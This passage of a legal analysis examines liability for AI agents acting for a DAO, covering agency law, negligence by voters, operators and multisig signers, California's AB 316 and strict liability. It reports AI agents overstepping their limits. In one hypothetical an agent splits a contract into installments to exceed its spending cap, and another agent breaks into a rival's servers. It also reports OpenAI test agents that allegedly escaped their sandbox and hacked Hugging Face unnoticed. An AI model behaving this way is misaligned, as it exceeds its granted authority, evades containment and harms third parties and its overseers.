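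*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) carries less weight as precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, but it deals directly with an attempt to blame the software. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not give refunds after travel, as another page on its website explained. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

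The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It also saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the website against another. A DAO could face the same reasoning if its AI agent tells a depositor something that contradicts the DAO's published rules.

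In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California found that a software company, rather than its software, could be a legal agent. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. Every employer rejected him, and he alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss his claim that Workday was the employers' agent under the discrimination statutes, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. She saw no reason to treat decisions made by software differently from those made by people. In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants too.

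*Mobley* suggests a way for courts to keep applying agency law without treating software as a person. If the contributor company runs the AI agent, a court can treat the software as the company's tool and the company as the DAO's legal agent. The court would then decide what authority the DAO gave the company, a kind of question courts have answered for centuries.

There are still few rulings on AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) found in June that few American statutes or decisions mentioned them explicitly. Litigation is growing, but much of it concerns damage rather than contracts. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a suit over attacks by OpenAI's AI agents. In November, California also sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards.

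Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in its 2026 registration statement that it was unclear whether and when an AI agent's actions could "create binding legal obligations on behalf of the user or deploying enterprise", as quoted by Blycha and colleagues. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that the company also expected possible claims from customers and users over rogue AI agents. Companies list many risks in such documents because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. UETA makes it fairly clear that an AI agent can bind its user, so Anthropic has better grounds for doubting when an agent does so than whether it can, especially when the agent has exceeded its instructions.

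### Proposal, prompt and code

An employer usually gives an employee one set of instructions, but a DAO's instructions exist in at least three versions. The token holders vote on a proposal, the operator turns it into a prompt, and a smart contract enforces some of it in code.

The versions can easily differ. Suppose the lending DAO's proposal allows "deals worth up to $500,000". The contributor company prompts the AI agent to keep each payment below $500,000, and the smart contract blocks any larger transfer. The AI agent agrees to pay $1 million in three installments. The deal complies with the prompt and the code but exceeds the proposal's limit.

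Between the DAO and the company, the proposal should prevail. Actual authority depends on what the principal communicated, and the proposal is the only version the token holders approved as a body. The company cannot enlarge its own powers by writing a loose prompt. Where the proposal is vague, a court would ask how a reasonable operator would have understood it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that incomplete instructions are a recognized problem in both computer science and law. A human dealmaker unsure whether the limit applied to each payment or to the whole contract would be expected to ask, and an operator can configure an AI agent to do the same.

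The answer is less clear when holders vote on executable code, as they did when the ENS DAO transferred tokens to a multisig. If the forum post describes a cap of $500,000 but the code mistakenly adds a zero, setting it at $5 million, the holders have approved both. The post is better evidence of what they wanted, since few of them read code. But an outsider who inspected the code and relied on the higher figure would have a good argument that the agent had apparent authority, because the DAO enacted that figure.

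A similar problem arises when an AI agent presents a digital credential that overstates what it may do. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether such a credential counts as a statement by the principal. It probably should if the DAO issued it, for the same reason that a company is responsible for the job title it prints on an employee's business card.

### Whether a public cap gives notice

The DAO would argue that the service company could have found the $500,000 cap in a minute, since the proposal and the vote are public. California's Civil Code protects outsiders from a restriction on a legal agent's authority unless they have "actual or constructive notice" of it. Constructive notice means the law treats people as knowing something whether or not they do.

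Publishing a limit on the agent's authority is probably not enough to put outsiders on notice of it. Under section 303 of RUPA, a partnership can file a statement with the state that limits a partner's authority, but except in land transactions, the filing does not by itself give outsiders notice. It would be odd if a forum post or blockchain entry did more than an official filing. Many suppliers also could not read a cap in a smart contract even if they found it.

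The circumstances can still make it unreasonable not to check for a cap. A firm that specializes in selling software to DAOs knows that their powers come from votes and where to find the proposals. A contract worth a sixth of the treasury also calls for more care than a monthly subscription. A court would therefore be more likely to enforce the cap against a specialist supplier than against a caterer at the DAO's annual conference.

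In response to the same uncertainty, some banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, Blycha and colleagues report. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that no agreed standard exists for checking what a customer has authorized an AI agent to do.

### Approval by vote or silence

The DAO can still adopt the $1 million contract after the AI agent has signed it, most clearly by a vote that identifies the contract and its price. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. A vote to approve "all recent operations" would probably fail that test if the contract was on page 40 of an attachment. If AI delegates cast the deciding votes, a court would also have to decide whose knowledge counted.

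Most DAOs are more likely to say nothing about an agent's act than to ratify it expressly. Silence can be enough, at least when the principal knows the facts. Page explains in *What Amounts To Ratification* that a principal ratifies by acquiescing with full knowledge while the other party performs in reliance, or by knowingly keeping the benefits. He also lists letting a court enter a default judgment on the contract, so a DAO that ignores lawsuits, as Ooki DAO did, risks ratifying its agent's contracts.

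Knowledge is difficult to prove in an organization with 2,000 members. A blockchain record of a transaction does not show that anyone understood it. The depositors' or supplier's lawyers would look for a forum thread about the contract, a treasury report that listed it, or a message to the five signers. If the DAO then used the service for three months, it would have little chance of successfully denying that it had approved the contract.

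Federal courts have protected principals who did not know of an agent's violation. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case about an unlawful text message advertisement from a marketing firm. One defendant had an agency relationship with the firm but was not liable, because it neither knew of the violation nor had information that should have made it investigate. California courts can require less proof of knowledge when an employee has committed a wrong. An appeals court quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* saw no error in a jury instruction that did not require actual knowledge.

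In the same federal case, the court held that nobody can ratify the act of someone who was not an agent and did not claim to be one. Under the Restatement a program cannot be an agent, so the DAO may be unable to ratify the program's act. It could instead ratify what the contributor company did through the program. Otherwise it could accept the contract as a new agreement, which would take effect when the DAO accepts it, not from the original signature.

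Even if silence does not ratify the contract, it can make the DAO liable. A person who knows that an outsider is about to rely on a mistaken belief about an agent's authority must take reasonable steps to correct it. If the signers learn of the contract on Monday and let the service company hire ten people on Friday, the company has a strong claim for its costs.

### The $1 million contract

The service company's knowledge matters under both views. The table shows four versions of the negotiations, assuming that the DAO itself counts as the AI agent's user and has not ratified the contract.

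| What the service company knew | Instrument view | Analogy view |
|---|---|---|
| It had read the proposal, including the cap | Probably not enforceable, because it knew of the mistake | Not enforceable |
| It relied only on the AI agent's signature | Enforceable for $1 million | Not enforceable |
| The DAO's website presented the AI agent as its buyer, with no limit | Enforceable for $1 million | Probably enforceable for $1 million |
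| The DAO had paid it for an earlier deal worth $800,000 | Enforceable for $1 million | Probably enforceable for $1 million |

The instrument and analogy views give different results only where the service company asked no questions. Under the instrument view, the AI agent's signature is the DAO's signature, and the cap is a private setting that failed. Under the analogy view, the company needs something from the DAO that suggested the agent had authority. The DAO's only relevant statement is the proposal, which grants the power and limits it in the same sentence, so the company can't rely on the grant and ignore the limit.

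If the service company relied on the signature alone, the lending DAO is liable on the $1 million contract under the instrument view but not under the analogy view. A California court would probably start from the instrument view, since both the Restatement and UETA treat software as a tool. The DAO's best response would be to argue, following *Mobley*, that the contributor company was the user. If that argument succeeded, the contract would not bind the DAO, because the contributor company's authority stopped at $500,000. The service company could then claim against the contributor company for wrongly implying that it had authority.

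That argument is weaker here than for a DAO that had hired a firm to make its deals. The token holders voted to let the AI agent sign, and the company only configured it. A court could reasonably conclude that the DAO was using the software to make its own contracts. This gives DAOs an odd incentive to pay a contractor to run their AI agent, because running it themselves leaves them more exposed to an oversized deal.

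The analogy view also has a weakness that the service company would emphasize. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the outsider can normally sue the agent. An AI agent has no money, so the outsider loses that claim unless a court holds the operator liable instead.

Even if the contract is enforceable, the DAO may owe less than $1 million. If the DAO cancels before work begins and the services would have cost the company $700,000 to provide, the company's loss is its $300,000 profit. If the contract is not enforceable but the DAO has already used some of the services, it will probably have to pay what those services were worth.

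The depositors have good reason to side with the DAO in this dispute, because any money the service company recovers from the treasury leaves less for them.

### The depositors' loss

The AI agent acted within its authority when it set the lending limits, because the token holders gave it that job and fixed no maximum. Under both views, the limits therefore count as the DAO's act, however reckless they were. Similarly, a human manager who makes terrible loans is still doing the assigned work.

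Even if the agent's act is attributed to the DAO, the depositors have a claim only if they show that the DAO broke a promise or committed a tort. If the deposit terms promised repayment on demand, they can easily show a broken promise, because the DAO has failed to repay and its reasons hardly matter. If the terms put lending losses on the depositors, they must show a tort, and the two views then lead to different results.

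Under the instrument view, a tool cannot be careless, so the depositors must identify a careless person, such as someone who approved, configured or supervised the AI agent. Under the analogy view, a court could compare the AI agent's limits with those that a careful human lending manager would have set. If the agent's limits fell short of that standard, the DAO would be liable as an employer would be, even if every person involved had taken reasonable care.

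Suppose the contributor company tested the AI agent thoroughly and the signers watched it properly, but it still set reckless limits. With no promise to rely on, the depositors would recover nothing under the instrument view but could claim the full $10 million under the analogy view. The analogy view would therefore protect the DAO from the service contract but expose it to a debt ten times as large. A DAO's lawyers should consider both claims before telling a court that their AI agent resembles an employee.

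A California court would probably hesitate to go that far, because the law does not yet recognize torts committed by software. It would be safer for the depositors to prove that a person was careless.

Under the analogy view, the DAO could argue that the AI agent acted outside the scope of its employment, but this defense would rarely help. An agent that moved deposits into risky trades to raise the DAO's income would still be serving the DAO's purpose. Diverting the money to an unrelated project might fall outside the scope, but a court would have to decide what it means for software to intend to serve anyone. The DAO would not have this defense under the instrument view.

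### Writing a clear mandate

Most of these disputes would be easier to resolve, and some would not arise, if the original proposal were more precise. A spending cap should apply to the total price over a contract's full term and should count related contracts with the same supplier together. Otherwise the AI agent can reach $1 million through a series of deals that each look small. The proposal should also state that it prevails over the prompt and the code. Finally, it should cap lending as well as spending, since the lending DAO limited only its $1 million spending risk and left its $10 million lending risk uncapped.

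The DAO should then enforce as much as it can in code. A smart contract can block payments above a cumulative cap and make the AI agent's keys expire after, say, 30 days. The operator needs to control the AI agent's email separately, for example by holding back any outgoing agreement above the cap. Standards for such controls are immature. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached final status.

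An approval threshold gives people a chance to catch unusual cases. The AI agent might sign contracts alone up to $100,000 and need approval from three of the five signers above that. The signers would then know about every large contract, which makes it harder for the DAO to claim later that it didn't know.

Limits on the AI agent's authority protect the DAO best when outsiders can see them. Every offer from the agent could state that no agreement above $500,000 binds the DAO until three named signers approve it. This works under both views, because a supplier who has read that statement cannot reasonably believe the agent has more authority, and cannot claim to have missed the mistake if the agent signs a larger agreement anyway.

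The proposal should name the people who can revoke the mandate and say how quickly they must act. Switching off the AI agent ends its actual authority but not its apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe the AI agent still acts for the DAO. The signers should therefore notify regular suppliers and shut down the AI agent's email account too.

Finally, the operator should keep records. *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use* advises organizations to make an AI agent's actions traceable and attributable, and Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* recommends logging consent when AI agents form contracts. For the lending DAO, useful records would include each prompt, the documents the AI agent consulted, its outputs and the exact version of the model. Developers can update commercial models, so the AI agent that signed in June may not behave like the one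 the company tested in March. The operator could store a digital fingerprint of each record on the blockchain to make later changes detectable. The depositors would ask for the same records, which could show whether the contributor company or the signers had seen the reckless limits in time to stop them.

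## Negligence of those who approved, configured, supervised or built the AI agent

Unless a court treats the AI agent like an employee, the depositors' tort claim depends on proving that someone was careless. The depositors can also sue the contributor company, the five signers and the developer for negligence, though these parties may hold no tokens and so not be liable as partners.

### What the depositors must prove

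Negligence has four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take care and must have breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would. The breach must have caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The claimant must also have suffered damage, which is easy to show here because the depositors are missing $10 million.

Duty is harder to establish because the depositors lost only money, and California's courts are cautious about negligence claims that involve no physical injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court refused compensation to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from a Los Angeles neighborhood. The court saw no sensible way to limit liability if every business with fewer customers could sue.

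Courts make an exception where the defendant and the claimant have a "special relationship", even without a contract. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary prepared a will that failed because he had not had it properly witnessed. The intended heir could sue him although she had never hired him. Among other things, courts consider how far the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant, how foreseeable the harm was and how closely the work was connected to the harm. The exception helps the depositors much more against people who worked on the lending system than against people less closely connected to it.

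To decide whether someone breached a duty of care, American lawyers often start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose. Under the formula, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a week of simulated lending costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 1%. That four-point reduction is worth $400,000 on average, so skipping the simulation is careless. Juries weigh the same factors, though they rarely have such exact numbers.

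### Voters and delegates

A careful voter would have noticed that the proposal capped spending but not lending, and would have asked for test results. Few of the 200 voters probably did either. The voters would argue that shareholders generally owe outsiders no duty of care when they vote, and that token holders should be treated the same way. This argument is weaker if the holders are partners, because partners who vote on who sets the lending limits are managing their own business.

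Each yes voter can also argue that their vote did not cause the loss. If the opponent cast the only "no" vote, holders of 38% of the tokens voted yes and holders of 2% voted no. Without the venture fund, the result would have been 26% to 2%, so the fund can say that its vote changed nothing. But every other yes voter can say the same, and if that were a defense, no one in a large majority would ever be responsible. Courts relax the test of whether the loss would have happened anyway when several people's acts together do more than enough to cause it, and California juries ask whether each act was a "substantial factor". The fund's 12% could well be one, but the small holder's 0.01% is too trivial to count.

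The fund may face more legal risk from promoting the DAO than from its vote. If it told depositors that experts had tested the AI agent, and had no reasonable basis for believing this, those who relied on the statement could sue for negligent misrepresentation. The depositors' lawyers would ask for the fund's messages to the contributor company and its internal notes on the proposal. A note from the day before the fund voted yes, pointing out the missing lending cap, would be damaging evidence that the fund knew about the problem when it voted.

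A delegate who owns no tokens can still have far more influence than most holders, for example by casting 10% of the tokens on other people's behalf. A paid delegate should at least read the proposal, and many delegates publish their reasons for each vote, which gives a claimant evidence. But a delegate owes duties mainly to the holders who lent the votes, so the depositors would still have to show that the delegate owed them a duty too. If the delegate were an AI agent, the depositors would have to consider claims against whoever configured it or gave it votes without checking how it used them.

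Holders who opposed the mandate or were absent face little risk of liability for negligence. The opponents tried to prevent the mandate. The absent holders did nothing, and the law rarely makes people liable for failing to protect strangers.

### The contributor company

The depositors' strongest claim is against the company. It knew that the AI agent would set limits on other people's money, and it presented itself as able to configure such a system. That is close to the special relationship in *Biakanja*. English law also restricts claims for purely financial loss, but the House of Lords allowed one in *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1995). Investors in the Lloyd's insurance market could sue the firms that had carelessly underwritten policies on their behalf, even without a contract, because the firms had taken responsibility for managing their affairs. Depositors in an English lending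 DAO would rely on the same reasoning.

The token holders fixed no maximum for lending, so a careful company would have proposed one and put it in the smart contract. It would have tested the AI agent against past market crashes, started it on a small part of the deposits and set an alarm for unusual limits. It would have repeated the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

Testing a language model can't prove it safe, but it can expose a common fault. Suppose the AI agent makes one decision an hour and sets a reckless limit once in every 100 decisions, or about every four days. If the runs are independent, a test of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A company that tested only 20 decisions would have an 18% chance. Both tests would probably miss a fault that appears once in a million decisions, and the company would not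 be careless for missing it.

The company might argue that other DAOs test no more than it did. Custom is evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner was liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Hand thought the whole industry had been slow to adopt them.

The company's most useful defense is therefore good test records, together with proof that nobody could have expected a test to find that kind of failure. This defense can fail quickly if the fault is reproducible, as LlamaRisk described the one at Aave. The company may also point to a term in which depositors agreed not to sue for negligence. Such a term must cover the company as well as the DAO, and in California it generally can't excuse gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care.

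Even if the depositors win against the company, they may not recover much money, because many contributors are small limited liability companies with few assets. The depositors could then sue the people who wrote the prompt and skipped the tests, since people who work for a company are still liable for their own torts.

### The multisig signers

The signers probably failed to act, so the main dispute is whether they had a duty to. A passer-by who sees a stranger's house on fire need not call anyone, but the law treats people who take on the job of protecting others differently. If the DAO's website told depositors that five named signers could halt the AI agent at any time, and depositors relied on that, the signers probably had to make reasonable efforts to halt it. They probably had no such duty if they had agreed only to replace lost keys.

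Acting for an organization would not excuse the people who approved, configured, supervised or built the agent from liability for their own negligence. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the board of a condominium complex ordered a resident to remove outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary. An intruder attacked her on the night she switched them off. California's supreme court let her sue the directors personally for their own conduct and held that their position did not protect them.

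Careful signers would know what counts as an emergency, receive the AI agent's alarms and be able to gather three keys quickly. The evidence would be in alarm logs and group chats, where an unanswered message reading "are these limits right?" could decide the case.

The signers would still be liable only for losses they could have prevented. Suppose an alarm reached all five when depositors had lost $2 million, and three of them could reasonably have switched off the AI agent before the loss passed $3 million. Their inaction then cost the depositors a further $7 million. If two signers had tried to use their keys and the other three had ignored them, only those three would be at fault. None of the three could escape liability by arguing that either of the other two could have supplied the missing key.

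A signer's best defense, other than having owed no duty, is that the right decision was unclear at the time. Switching off a lending agent can also cause losses, for instance by leaving borrowers unable to add collateral. A signer who looked into the alarm and made a sensible judgment that turned out wrong was not negligent.

### The developer

The developer is furthest from the depositors because it sold a general-purpose model to thousands of customers and may never have heard of the lending DAO. A careful developer tests its model, warns customers about known weaknesses and announces changes that could affect them. The depositors would need evidence of a specific failure, such as the developer advertising the model for finance while withholding an internal report that the model often ignores numerical limits.

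Without that, the developer can say that the contributor company chose the use, wrote the prompt and decided how much money to put at risk. It would also argue that the gas leak case rejected a duty to everyone who might lose money through any customer's software. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts are unsure whether the builder of a model or the business using it should bear the blame. When a badly configured lending agent causes a financial loss, the business is the better candidate.

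### Reaching the treasury through someone's carelessness

Who was careless also affects whether the depositors can collect from the DAO. A partnership is liable for wrongs that a partner commits in the ordinary course of its business. Like any employer, it is also liable for its employees' wrongs, but generally not for a contractor's. So if only the contributor company was careless, the depositors might have a $10 million claim against a small company but no claim on the DAO's $6 million treasury unless the deposit terms promised repayment.

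| Careless party | Most that party could owe | Whether the DAO would owe it too |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund, through its vote | $10 million, if it owed the depositors a duty | Yes, if the fund is a partner |
| Contributor company | $10 million | Only if the DAO closely controlled its work or was itself careless, for example in choosing it |
| Signers who ignored the alarm | $7 million | Probably, because they act for the DAO |
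| Developer | $10 million, but a duty is unlikely | No |

The depositors can't recover more than $10 million in total, but they don't have to collect a set share from each defendant. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, so if the treasury paid $6 million and the company could pay only $1 million, the depositors could seek the last $3 million from the careless signers. The venture fund, which can owe money as a partner even without fault, would have good reason to help them prove that the company was careless, because it might then recover what it had paid.

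### Keeping or giving up the off switch

The signers face a claim because they could have stopped the AI agent. If they had destroyed their keys beforehand, they could truthfully say that they had no way to intervene. The law therefore seems to favor signers who destroy their keys over those who keep them and miss an alarm, although depositors are safer when signers keep their keys. Developers have the same incentive to give up control, since they can cut off a customer if they host the model but not if they publish it for download.

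In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), the English Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers with real control over software owe duties to the people whose property depends on them. A company said that hackers had deprived it of the keys to bitcoin worth billions of dollars, and sued developers who, it alleged, controlled the software and could restore its access. The developers replied that they were a changing group of volunteers with no such control. The court let the case continue, but it ended without a trial, so the question remains open. Because the argued duty depends on control, developers could still conclude that they are safer without it.

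But giving up control is also an act, and it can be careless. A driver who jumps out of a moving car can't defend the crash by saying that nobody was driving. The depositors would sue over the signers' earlier act of leaving a lending agent running with no way to stop it. If working keys would have limited the loss to $3 million, destroying them cost the depositors the same $7 million as ignoring the alarm, and the signers would have gained nothing by doing it.

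This reply works only against someone who had control and gave it up when the danger was foreseeable. It doesn't work against a founder who destroyed a key years before anyone proposed an AI agent, or against someone who declined to become a signer. Destroying a key can even be the careful choice, because it prevents theft. An attacker used a stolen private key to take about $55 million from bZx's users. This excuse is weaker for the lending DAO, because a thief would need three of its five keys.

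Signers can also leave safely. People who have undertaken to protect others can generally stop if they don't leave them worse off than before. A signer who gives notice and passes the role to a competent successor meets that condition, but one who deletes their key and leaves the other signers a key short may not.

The incentive is still a problem when a DAO first looks for signers and sensible people decline. A narrow written duty would help, such as a promise to respond to a defined alarm within 24 hours. The DAO could also agree to pay the legal costs of signers who act in good faith. Either would make people less afraid to keep the switch, without excusing a signer who ignores it.

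### Wrongs that require intent

Negligence matters more with AI agents because many other rules depend on intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, applies to a person who *intentionally* enters a computer without permission. It also does not let people sue under it for compensation over negligent software design.

Suppose the lending DAO's AI agent had broken into a rival's servers to copy its interest rates. A human employee who did that would have committed a crime, but the AI agent is not a person, and the contributor company neither wanted the intrusion nor knew of it. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned of such cases that "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc). That outcome is not certain, because the rival might have a negligence claim if the company had given the AI agent internet access without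 sensible limits. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, probably no one would be liable.

Ayres and Balkin would judge an AI program by what it did, as if a person with ordinary intentions had done it, instead of looking for intent in the program. They would hold the people who design or use it to a standard of reasonable care or something stricter, and they argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software. For the break-in, a court would compare the agent's conduct with what it would have expected of a human researcher in the same job, and the DAO or the company would be liable if the agent fell short.

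Negligence works well as a basis for compensation. It is less suitable for punishment, because criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, with good reason, and it would be harsh to imprison someone for failing to predict a program's behavior. Courts must also decide what counts as reasonable conduct for an AI agent, which works differently from a person. A lending manager who set 400 limits overnight would be careless because no human could think about that many, but an AI agent that did the same might not be.

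### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, removed one defense by adding section 1714.46 to the Civil Code from January 1, 2026. The section applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. According to the partial text in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

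AB 316 prevents a defendant in a negligence case from arguing that the AI agent broke the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the loss, as an unforeseeable act by an independent person can. The statute does not create a new kind of liability, so the depositors must still prove duty, breach and causation. Defendants can still raise other defenses, including with evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault.

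Defendants can no longer argue that the AI agent acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an AI agent would do what it did. This distinction will be awkward to apply because good lawyers will recast many versions of the first argument as the second. A judge would probably let the contributor company show what it tested and what the results led it to expect, but not let it present the AI agent as a separate culprit.

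The section covers the developer, the contributor company and the DAO, which used the AI agent to run its business. It is less clear whether it covers the signers, because having the power to shut off the AI is not obviously "using" it. The signers have little need for the barred defense anyway, since the claim against them is that they failed to act.

### The suits against OpenAI

The first big test of these rules involves a company rather than a DAO. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 700 agents took part.

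Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. Hugging Face did not sue. LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices, and argues that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking statute. It seeks a court order against further intrusions but no damages.

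That statute requires knowledge. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It points to their decision to run the tests without the usual cyber safeguards, and cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the AI agents. But AB 316 cannot establish knowledge that no employee had. Switching off a safeguard may show carelessness without showing that anyone expected a break-in at another company.

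LASST must also show that it suffered a loss of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California's supreme court accepted a similar diversion of resources in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so this part of LASST's case is stronger than it looks. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

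The State of California sued the same two defendants in the same court on November 16. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a wrong that interferes with the rights of a whole community. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices.

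Although the state did not plead negligence, its allegations would fit a negligence case well. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without the protections it gives its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". *The T.J. Hooper* would undercut that reply as a defense to negligence, because it held that following industry practice does not rule out negligence. The reply could even help the state show that the attack was foreseeable, since every major lab had identified the problem.

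Litigation consultant Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to treat an AI system's surprising conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. He advises companies to document their risk controls. Failures tend to look predictable in hindsight, and records from before the event are the best protection against that bias.

Four nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court on November 12, asking it to halt the development of advanced AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). A Florida case from June is closer to what the depositors would plead. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT for negligence and strict liability, among other claims (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman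 over ChatGPT public safety risks*). The two California suits over Hugging Face are at an early stage, so they offer arguments but no precedents yet. Some members of Congress would rather settle developers' liability by statute.

### When the operator is a DAO

Lopez (2026) writes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, "so California knew whom to sue". OpenAI had built the models and was running them. It has an office in San Francisco and enough money to pay a judgment. It also published a technical report on the incident, which LASST then used against it.

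With the lending DAO, the developer built the model, the contributor company configured it, the token holders approved it and the signers could stop it. Each can blame the other three, although AB 316 stops them from blaming the AI agent. A jury could find that the company should have set a maximum, that the holders should have asked for one and that the signers should have noticed there was none. But the depositors have to prove each failure separately, against people who may use false names.

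Knowledge is also more scattered in a DAO. When the state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, it can point to a company whose staff report to managers. In a DAO, one contributor may have seen a bad test result, another may have known how much money was at risk, and neither may have had a duty to tell the other. Nobody has to write an incident report. Some evidence is easier to get, though, because the votes, the transactions and often the forum arguments are public from the start, while LASST had to rely mostly on what OpenAI chose to publish.

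The depositors should therefore start with the contributor company, which is identifiable and made the most important technical decisions, and demand its test records before they are lost. Those records would also show what the company told the signers and the venture fund. If they show that everyone took reasonable care, the negligence claims fail, and the depositors would have to rely on the deposit terms or on a rule that imposes liability without fault.

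## Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the depositors could win even if the contributor company's records showed that everyone had been careful. They would need to prove only that the AI agent caused their loss and that the rule covers the defendant. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the main argument for such rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), before anyone applied it to AI.

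### Care and the amount of risky activity

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only for lapses that a court can detect. Suppose a company could pay an engineer $20,000 a year to review its AI agent's prompts, and the review would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 1% to 0.5%, saving $50,000 a year on average. If no outsider can tell a thorough review from a hasty one, the company can keep the $20,000 and still look careful in court. Under strict liability, if the loss occurred, it would owe the $10 million however careful it looked, so it has a reason to pay for the review.

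A negligence rule also gives careful parties no reason to limit how much they do. Suppose a DAO could put its AI agent in charge of up to four lending markets. Testing costs $50,000 per market, and each tested market still has a 1% chance of losing $10 million of deposits, an expected loss of $100,000.

| Market | Profit before testing | Profit after testing | Profit minus average harm to depositors |
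|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 |
| Second | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Third | $120,000 | $70,000 | −$30,000 |
| Fourth | $60,000 | $10,000 | −$90,000 |

Under negligence, the DAO tests the agent and owes nothing for any remaining losses, so it opens all four markets. Under strict liability, it opens only the first two, because the other two would earn it $80,000 but cost depositors an average of $200,000, which it would have to repay. In theory, a court could find it negligent to open the fourth market at all, but judges rarely consider whether a business should have been smaller.

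Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the business, such as people living near a blasting site. Customers who understand a risk can demand a better price, so the business pays for the risk even without a lawsuit. Depositors are customers and could in principle demand more interest, but they can't test the AI agent, so the interest rate probably doesn't reflect the agent's risk. Most of the argument therefore still applies to them.

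### Defendants who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that strict liability deters poor defendants too little because they can't pay more than they own. Suppose a small contractor with $1.2 million in assets runs an AI agent. As before, a $50,000 test cuts the chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 1%, which reduces the public's expected loss by $400,000. But the contractor can pay at most $1.2 million, so the test reduces its own expected payment by only $48,000, from $60,000 to $12,000. That is less than the test costs, so the contractor skips it.

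Under negligence, the same contractor would run the test, because a careful defendant owes nothing, so the test would save it the full $60,000. A defendant this poor therefore takes less care under strict liability than under negligence.

Small developers might also leave the market. A large AI company can spread a $10 million judgment over millions of customers, but the same judgment would bankrupt a two-person firm. Full liability could also stop developers from releasing free models that do far more good than harm, because they would pay for the harm but earn almost none of the benefits. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a firm ought to leave if its product does more harm than good, but that holds only if the firm earns the product's benefits as well as paying for its harm.

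A guarantee of full compensation can make victims careless too. Depositors would have little reason to spread their savings or to avoid a lender that offers suspiciously high rates. Strict liability rules usually address this by reducing damages for claimants who were also at fault. A court might reduce the depositors' damages a little because anyone could see that $6 million backed $10 million of deposits.

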